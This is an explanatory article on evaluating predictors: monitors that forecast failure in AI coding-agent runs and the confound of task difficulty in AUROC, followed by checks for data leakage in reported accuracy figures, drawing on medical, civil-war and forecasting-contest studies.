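Scoring runs at fixed turns creates another problem, because a run that ends at turn 8 cannot be scored at turn 10. In the SWE-agent collection, 79,929 runs could be scored at turn 2, 63,657 at turn 10 and 35,554 at turn 20. If the runs that stop early are unusually hard to predict, accuracy will rise at later checkpoints even if the extra turns do not improve the monitor's predictions.

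To rule this out, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored the same group, the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, at every early checkpoint. The AUROC within tasks rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10, so the extra turns did carry information. The fixed group is useful only for comparing checkpoints, because nobody knows at turn 1 which runs will reach turn 10. The 0.509 therefore does not estimate accuracy on all runs at turn 1.

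### A score that knows only the task

Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 100 times and fails 90 times, then attempts an easy task 100 times and fails 10 times. A score based only on the task would be 0.9 for every run of the hard task and 0.1 for every run of the easy one. Pairing each of the 100 failed runs with each of the 100 successful runs gives 10,000 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points per pair | Points |
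|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 1 | 8,100 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 90 × 10 = 900 | ½ | 450 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 10 × 90 = 900 | ½ | 450 |

The total is 9,000 points, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score separates the harder task from the easier one but doesn't help decide which of the harder task's runs to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found two real tasks like this from the web framework Django. One agent solved one task nine times out of ten and the other once out of ten, so a score based on the task alone again has an AUROC of 0.90 overall and 0.5 within each task.

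In the example, 18% of the pairs compare two runs of the same task. That share is close to zero when there are thousands of tasks, and it was at most 0.07% in the study's collections. A monitor that ranked runs of the same task perfectly would therefore gain only about 0.0003 in overall AUROC over one that ranked them at random.

The remedy is the *within-task AUROC*, which compares each failed run only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. It averages the results across model–task pairs, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. A predictor gets no credit for recognising hard tasks, which is appropriate because anyone deciding whether to stop a run already knows the task. Only pairs with both outcomes count, so the result applies to tasks that the model sometimes, but not always, solves.

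### How far the predictors fall

On the SWE-agent runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report both figures for the same predictions.

| Predictor | Runs scored | AUROC, all runs | AUROC within task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

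After five turns, the predictor's lead over chance is 0.186 overall but only 0.043 when runs are compared within the same task. The difficulty oracle has the highest overall AUROC in the table, though it uses no information about the run itself. The fixed group of runs is followed only to turn 10, so part of the later rise to 0.653 may reflect which runs were left.

The drop was larger on SWE-rebench. Between turns 2 and 20, the overall AUROC was 0.660 to 0.672, but the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501. On LiveClawBench, predictors with overall AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752 had within-task AUROCs of 0.498 to 0.542. In another test on LiveClawBench, the model's record on its other attempts at the same task gave an overall AUROC of 0.894, which is within the range that published monitors report. Adding the complete current run raised it only to 0.923.

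On LiveClawBench, which covers 17 models, telling weak models from strong ones did little to raise the overall AUROC. Predicting failure from the model alone gave an AUROC of 0.568, while predicting it from only the task's domain and difficulty rating gave 0.826.

Published monitors did no better within tasks:

- Automata scored 0.565 overall after one turn and 0.507 within tasks.
- EarlyEval, which its developers built to shorten benchmark tests by predicting their results, scored up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task figure at that point was necessarily 0.500, and it was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step. Even at the end of the run it stayed below 0.58, against 0.77 overall.
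- Probes of internal activations averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks for the two models tested. Three simple measures of length did better than the best probe overall, by 0.029 to 0.093, but scored only 0.50 within tasks.

The probe result for one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, is based on 142 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. That is enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

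Failures of weaker models were easier to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that ability is the cause, but it is a reason to test a monitor on the model it will watch.

### Whether stopping runs early pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks each policy solved. With 2 million tokens, a policy that chose tasks partly by how often another model had solved them completed 162 of 500, while a policy that tried every task in turn completed 53. The first policy also relied on each task's average token use, calculated from all the recorded runs, which an operator facing new tasks would not have.

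Adding a monitor to this kind of policy did not help. On 250 held-out tasks, the policy solved between 0.6 and 4.2 fewer tasks with a monitor, differences small enough to be chance. Stopping a run that would have succeeded loses the solution and wastes the tokens already used, so a monitor has to be quite accurate before stopping runs helps. Using simulated monitors, the researchers estimated that the within-task AUROC at turn 5 would have to reach about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. The monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. These thresholds come from one model's recorded runs and would differ elsewhere.

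### Monitors trained on prefixes

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a recurrent neural network to update, after every step, its estimate of whether a run will fail, using 62,227 runs from four benchmarks. The network never receives a run's final length, so its inputs don't leak that information as fractional checkpoints do.

The test does not control for task, however. Every task in the test set also appears in training, and one of the benchmarks, TerminalBench, has 24,077 training runs of 89 tasks, about 270 per task. A network that recognises the task from the text can learn that task's failure rate. The researchers state that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks, and none of the baselines in their main comparison predicts failure from the task alone.

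The results also depend on the horizon, which is how far ahead the network must predict failure. When it had to predict failure at any later point, its area under the precision-recall curve on TerminalBench was 0.963, but guessing would score about 0.76 because 76% of the prefixes in that test came from failed runs. When a prefix counted as positive only if the run failed within three more steps, the network scored 0.556, against about 0.07 for guessing. With this shorter horizon, the network gains by recognising that a run is about to end. Long runs also supply more prefixes and therefore more of the score. The study doesn't include a baseline that only counts steps, which would show how much these two effects matter.

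### Probes that stop runs early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to stop runs within their first six rounds. They tested three small models on a crafting game and a shopping website, with 800 runs for each combination of model and task. After each round, a probe predicted the risk of failure from the model's activations at the end of its action, and the system stopped the run if that risk was above a threshold. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. In the best case, stopping runs early reduced the number of generated tokens by 60.2%.

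Ruan and colleagues placed their checkpoints at fixed rounds, so a run's final length cannot leak into the prediction. But more than a third of the runs finished within two rounds, and Ruan and colleagues calculated each round's AUROC only on the runs still going, so the AUROCs for different rounds cover different sets of runs.

Ruan and colleagues also made sure that no probe scored a task it had trained on. This stops a probe from memorising a task's failure rate, but it can still detect that a new task looks hard. The AUROCs compare runs of different tasks, so the 0.86 that one model reached after a single round may partly reflect difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probes performed near chance, which points the same way, although that study used larger models and coding tasks. Ruan and colleagues have four to eight attempts at each task, so they could calculate the within-task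 AUROC from their existing data.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, also predicted failure after one step, for agents that answer questions by searching. They gave some agents bad search results. Using features such as word overlap between the question and the result, they reached AUROCs of 0.796 and 0.849 for two models. Without the runs that got shuffled, off-topic results, the AUROCs fell to 0.751 and 0.763. Predicting after the first step keeps the run's final length out of the inputs, but the comparison still mixes questions of different difficulty.

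### Detecting failure in complete runs

Naagarajan and Streif tried to recognise failed runs after they had ended, using 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 succeeded. Step count gave an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length gave 0.640. Failed runs tended to have longer transcripts than successful ones in airline tasks (AUROC 0.740) but slightly shorter ones in retail tasks (0.456).

Their own detector measures how far the model's activations stray from their average in successful runs. It scored 0.787, and 0.679 after the researchers removed the part that transcript length could explain. They report airline and retail runs separately but do not compare failed and successful runs of the same task, so their analysis controls for length but only partly for task. Length and task are hard to separate. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 coding runs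 and found that the usual link between longer runs and failure reverses after controlling for task difficulty.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) give the best evidence that runs of the same task differ visibly. They generated 50 runs of each task with each of three models, converted every action and result into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the AUROC separately for each task. Their classifier, Precog-RM, reached 0.925 to 0.950 on a customer-service benchmark and 0.777 to 0.865 on a medical one. On the medical benchmark, they deleted each run's last step because it stated the diagnosis that decided the outcome.

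These figures are for complete runs and control fully for task but not for length. The classifier also needs labelled runs of the same task, about 33 in this test. A version for unfinished runs stops a run only when its prediction has high confidence. At its strictest reported setting on the customer-service benchmark, it stopped 45% of runs, was correct for 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. If the stopped runs were of average length, it stopped them a little past halfway. The 84% is not comparable with an AUROC, because it also depends on how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

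### Restarting runs to find where they failed

A monitor cannot recognise a failing run before something has gone wrong in it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when this happens by restarting agents from the middle of failed runs:

1. They ran an agent eight times on each of 150 coding tasks and selected failed runs of the 21 tasks that it had solved two to six times.
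2. They rebuilt the exact state of the files at chosen steps of each failed run.
3. From each of these steps, they restarted the agent at least eight times with the steps it had left, and recorded how often it succeeded.
4. They added restarts where the success rate fell most, to find the step with the largest drop.

This took an average of 331 restarts for each of the 47 failed runs they analysed. The largest drop in the chance of success came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return, after which they could be fairly sure that the chance of success was below 15%, came a median of six steps later. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps without one decisive mistake.

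Task difficulty cannot explain a drop, since every restart has the same task, agent and history as the original run. Run length is still a problem, though a smaller one, because a restart from a late step has fewer steps left, and 31% of restarts ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave restarts the full step allowance in ten of the runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and came later in the other four.

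The agent's runs averaged 61 steps, so a decisive step 28% of the way through would fall at about step 17. Many runs may therefore still be going well at turn 5 or 10, which would help explain why early monitors do little better than chance within tasks. The decisive step is also hard to spot. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading something, often just before it settled on a wrong diagnosis. When four language models read the failed runs and marked the first mistake, only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step.

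Knowing where a run fails would be valuable. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from scratch at points where their measurements favoured restarting, and gave it only the remaining steps. It succeeded in 39% of 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. They calculated that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate on these tasks by seven percentage points.

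## Checking a reported accuracy figure

Readers of a paper or a vendor's brochure often have to decide how far to believe a single number, such as an AUROC of 0.92. Some checks take a few minutes with the text, others need the data or the code, and the strongest takes months of waiting. It makes sense to start with the easiest, because a figure that fails an early check may not be worth checking further.

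### Checks from the text

The quickest check is to compare the score with earlier results on the same problem. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post by Kapoor and Narayanan in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, describes a study in which researchers claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, though earlier researchers had found it hard to tell in advance whether a song would succeed. The 97% came from leakage, because the researchers had tested the model on data identical or very similar to its training data. *Scientific American* and Axios had already covered the result.

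A near-perfect score is most suspicious when experts with full information often get the answer wrong. An ordinary score is only weak evidence against leakage, since leakage can also raise a poor model's score to a believable 0.85.

The next check is whether a reader can work out from the methods section the prediction date (the day the model scored each unit), which entries the model could use by then, and how long the researchers waited for the event. If the researchers write only that they collected patients with and without a disease, they probably counted back from the diagnosis or had no prediction date. In either case, some inputs may date from after the event.

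The paper should also report where the controls came from, the date assigned to each control and the number of controls per case. Using healthy volunteers as controls is a warning sign if the model is meant for patients with symptoms. High precision in a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls is another, and the reader can use the sensitivity and specificity to recalculate the precision at the real base rate.

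The last thing to check is the number of events in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found that nine compared models without a significance test or margin of error. One team reported an AUROC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than four simpler ones.

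Kapoor and Narayanan also found leakage in four of the 12 papers, and according to Princeton University's project page, reading the papers would not have revealed any of those errors.

### Removing suspect inputs in tiers

A reader with access to the data can group the inputs by how likely they are to be consequences of the event, then remove the groups in order, most suspect first, retraining and retesting the model after each removal. It is best to choose the groups before seeing any results. If removing one or two inputs makes the AUROC fall sharply, the reported figure depends on them, and the reader has to ask whether they would be available and useful in practice.

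Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues did this with a yearly American telephone survey in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). Many published models use the survey's answers to identify people who have had a heart attack, and the models' AUROCs cluster around 0.89. The researchers trained ten types of model, from logistic regression to large pre-trained networks, on answers from 442,067 people who took part in 2022, 5.7% of whom said a doctor had diagnosed them with a heart attack.

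| Inputs | AUROC, ten models | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.891–0.893 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Without diagnosed angina or coronary disease, and without chest scans | 0.840–0.844 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Also without a previous stroke | 0.831–0.836 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Only 15 items that people can report themselves | 0.818–0.823 | 0.21–0.22 |

Removing two inputs, the heart-disease diagnosis and the chest scan, lowered the AUROC of every model by about 0.05, while the choice of model changed it by less than 0.005. Agreement between several kinds of model on a figure is therefore not reassuring, because they all had the same inputs. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than a third, and this drop matters more to a screening programme that can follow up only the highest-ranked people.

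The 0.05 does not measure leakage alone. Participants report whether they have ever had each diagnosis, so the data don't show whether it came before the heart attack. Angina often precedes a heart attack and is then a real warning sign, but doctors may also diagnose heart disease while treating the attack. Even the last row may contain leakage, since its 15 items include general health and days of poor physical health, and a heart attack can worsen both. The researchers acknowledge that other traces of medical care remain and that the models identify people who have survived a heart attack rather than predict new ones.

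They also took models that left out the two suspect inputs and ran them unchanged on 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.0016, which is good evidence that the models are stable from year to year, but it doesn't rule out leakage. A model that relied on the angina answer would probably have passed this test too, because people who have had heart attacks will report angina in any year's survey.

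The AUROC also doesn't measure what share of the people a model flags have had a heart attack. In the 2023 results, one of the models found 86% of the people who had had a heart attack, with a specificity of 66% at the chosen threshold. With a base rate of 5.4%, only about one in eight of the people it flagged had had one.

Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli (2026) report a much larger fall for ovarian cancer in *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*, using 1,101 samples from an American screening trial. With every numeric field as an input, four of five standard models had AUROCs of 0.9999 or higher. They then removed fields whose names suggested administrative or follow-up data, such as exit status, age at exit and eligibility. A model that used only blood markers had an AUROC of 0.71.

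Searching field names takes minutes and is worth doing on any dataset, although it misses leaks in fields whose names look harmless. The near-perfect scores are strong evidence of leakage, but the drop to 0.71 does not measure its size, because the blood-marker model also lost all the clinical and lifestyle inputs, some of which may be legitimate. When the researchers tested those inputs alone, after the same clean-up, the AUROC was 0.973. They attribute this to well-established risk factors, but no known set of risk factors identifies ovarian cancer nearly so well, so a leak probably remains. Removing the clinical inputs one at a time would help find it.

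### Scoring with trivial inputs

A model can also gain accuracy from differences between cases and controls that are unrelated to the skill claimed for it. A reader can check for these by scoring the same test set with one trivial input at a time, as the history-only baseline does. Other single-input baselines are just as easy to run.

| Score each unit only by | A high AUROC suggests |
|---|---|
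| The date of its record | Cases and controls come from different periods, or follow-up was too short |
| The length of its record | Researchers cut the controls' records by a different rule |
| Its number of visits, tests or posts | Cases simply left more data than controls |
| Whether it has had the event before | Most of the events are repeats |
| Age and sex | The other inputs may add little |
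| Its hospital, country or task | The model may recognise the group, not the unit at risk |

A reported accuracy should worry the reader if a trivial input alone scores almost as high. If record length alone scores 0.80 and the model scores 0.83, there is little evidence that the model has learned anything about the disease. Age is an exception because it can be a legitimate predictor.

A low score rules out only the clue that was tested, and several weak clues can together inflate accuracy. Someone without the data can ask the vendor to run these tests, which take an afternoon at most and don't require sharing patient records.

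### Plotting accuracy against the gap

Retraining the model on records truncated at several gaps before the event, as in the pancreatic cancer study, shows how accuracy changes with the gap. If accuracy drops steeply when the last few weeks are removed, the model depends on precursors, which is a problem for a claim of early warning.

A curve that stays high at very long gaps can also be a bad sign. If a model still scores 0.90 ten years before a fast-growing cancer is diagnosed, the inputs probably reflect something about how the researchers chose the cases and controls. Stable risk factors such as smoking can also keep a curve fairly high, so the next step would be to test how well those factors and the trivial inputs predict on their own.

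Accuracy that rises as the horizon lengthens also needs an explanation, such as the short follow-up in the mammogram study.

A vendor who reports accuracy at only one gap between the end of the data and the event may have chosen the most flattering one, so it is reasonable to ask for accuracy at two or three others. The resulting curve comes from event-anchored tests, so even a good curve doesn't replace a cohort test.

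### Re-running the analysis: forecasts of civil war

Some errors appear only when someone reads the code and repeats the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on civil war, where several teams had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression. Their search found 124 papers, and they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data.

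Four of the 12 papers had errors, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the last had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regressions had been built to explain past wars rather than to forecast. Leakage had inflated the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex models fit the false patterns better.

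If errors fell at random on four of the 12 papers, the chance of their hitting exactly those four would be 1 in 495. But the errors were not independent, since two of the teams made the same one, and reviewers may look harder at surprising results. Still, a large advantage for a complex model on a small, noisy dataset is a good reason to ask for the code. The re-analysis did not cover papers without shared code, and a reader has no way to check those.

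### Checklists and reporting standards

Reading someone else's code is slow, so several groups have tried to make authors state the important choices in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet has 21 questions, and the answers should rule out each of their three types of leakage: unclean splits, illegitimate inputs and an unrepresentative test set. Authors can justify inputs in groups.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four faulty papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they already knew the errors. An author who mistakenly believes that an input is legitimate will say so on the sheet, but a reviewer can then see the argument and dispute it. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give false assurance.

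Nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, social science and medicine agreed on the contents of REFORMS, a broader checklist of 32 items. It also covers errors of interpretation, such as calling a model ready for clinical use when nobody has tested it outside the original setting. AI Snake Oil cites the benefits of reporting standards in other fields, but reports no test of REFORMS itself and concedes that a checklist is far from enough.

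The usual reporting standard for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024. It covers both regression and machine learning models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues followed it and state clearly that their outcome is a past heart attack. Good reporting makes it much easier to do the earlier checks from the text, but a study can report every choice accurately and still have a leak.

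### Software that looks for leakage

Software can check some of this automatically. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a package for the statistics language R that keeps each patient, laboratory batch or study on one side of the split and fills in missing values using the training data alone. After the model has run, the package looks for near-duplicate records and for single inputs that track the outcome too closely. It also shuffles the outcomes many times to test whether the model's score is better than chance.

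To test the package, Korkmaz simulated 9,000 datasets, most of them with a planted leak. When the data contained no real signal and at least 250 records, the shuffling test detected three of the four kinds of leak every time. The fourth kind, a future measurement moved into the present, carried no information about the outcome in these datasets, so there was nothing to detect.

The shuffling test was much less useful when the data contained some signal, as real data usually do. It flagged 84% of the clean datasets, because it detects any link between predictions and outcomes, whether legitimate or not. With 100 records, it flagged 65% of the datasets with a leaked future measurement and 57% of the clean ones. Leaks of this kind matter most for forecasting, and the test barely distinguished them from legitimate prediction.

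At the threshold that Korkmaz used, the single-input check flags only inputs that reach an AUROC of about 0.95 by themselves. It would not flag the scan order in the cancer example, which had an AUROC of 0.83.

Korkmaz also tested the package on real gene measurements from 2,015 patients in 14 ovarian cancer studies. A careful analysis predicted three-year survival with an AUROC of 0.610, and a deliberately leaky one reached 0.810. Of the 0.200 difference, 0.093 came from three planted inputs, 0.035 from letting the same study appear in both training and test data, and 0.072 from a different way of choosing genes, which is not leakage. The single-input check missed one of the planted inputs, a noisy copy of the outcome, but a second check that considers all the inputs jointly flagged the leaky data.

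Korkmaz states that the package cannot prove that there is no leakage. It also cannot determine when an entry reached a hospital's system or why a doctor ordered a test, so someone who knows the data still has to check these by hand.

### Testing on events that have not happened yet

The strongest check is to make the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. The developers fix the model, list the units it will score and the prediction horizon, store the predictions where nobody can change them, and wait for the outcomes. Because the events have not yet occurred, no input can contain the outcome, and nobody can select data by counting back from the event. Testing on a later year of existing data is weaker, because some inputs may have been recorded after the event.

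Precursors, repeat events and easy controls can still inflate the result. In medicine, alerts can also affect the outcome, as with the sepsis model, so it is best to run a model at first without showing its alerts to clinicians.

Forecasting contests work this way by design. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly asks AI systems (bots) and professional forecasters the same questions about future events. According to Metaculus, ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 contest, and the bots could not see their forecasts. The organisers picked the ten best bots using only the other questions, so that a bot could not join the team through luck on those 99. They then combined the forecasts within each team.

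For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability the professionals gave to it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column converts that average into the probability the bots would have given to the true outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

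| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

In summer 2026, the professionals were ahead of the bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap was large a year earlier, and leakage of past outcomes can't explain why the bots have almost closed it. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

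A statistical tie doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest advantage for either side was possible. The result also describes the contest rather than any fixed model, since bot makers could change their systems during the season. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days that the professionals had for each question, so they may have seen later news.

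The questions also have to be short-term, or the contest would take years. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this limits what anyone can conclude from Metaculus's results. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the point is sound. A bot that forecasts next month's petrol price well may not be as good at forecasting wars five years ahead.

Live tests still need a trivial baseline. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, on ForecastBench, another live test. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants can see a price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated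 what an entrant would score by copying that price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the newer price on the day the forecasts were due, and 442 of them did significantly worse than that price. The top AI system and the superforecasters both beat it, but neither lead was significant after correcting for 527 comparisons. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.
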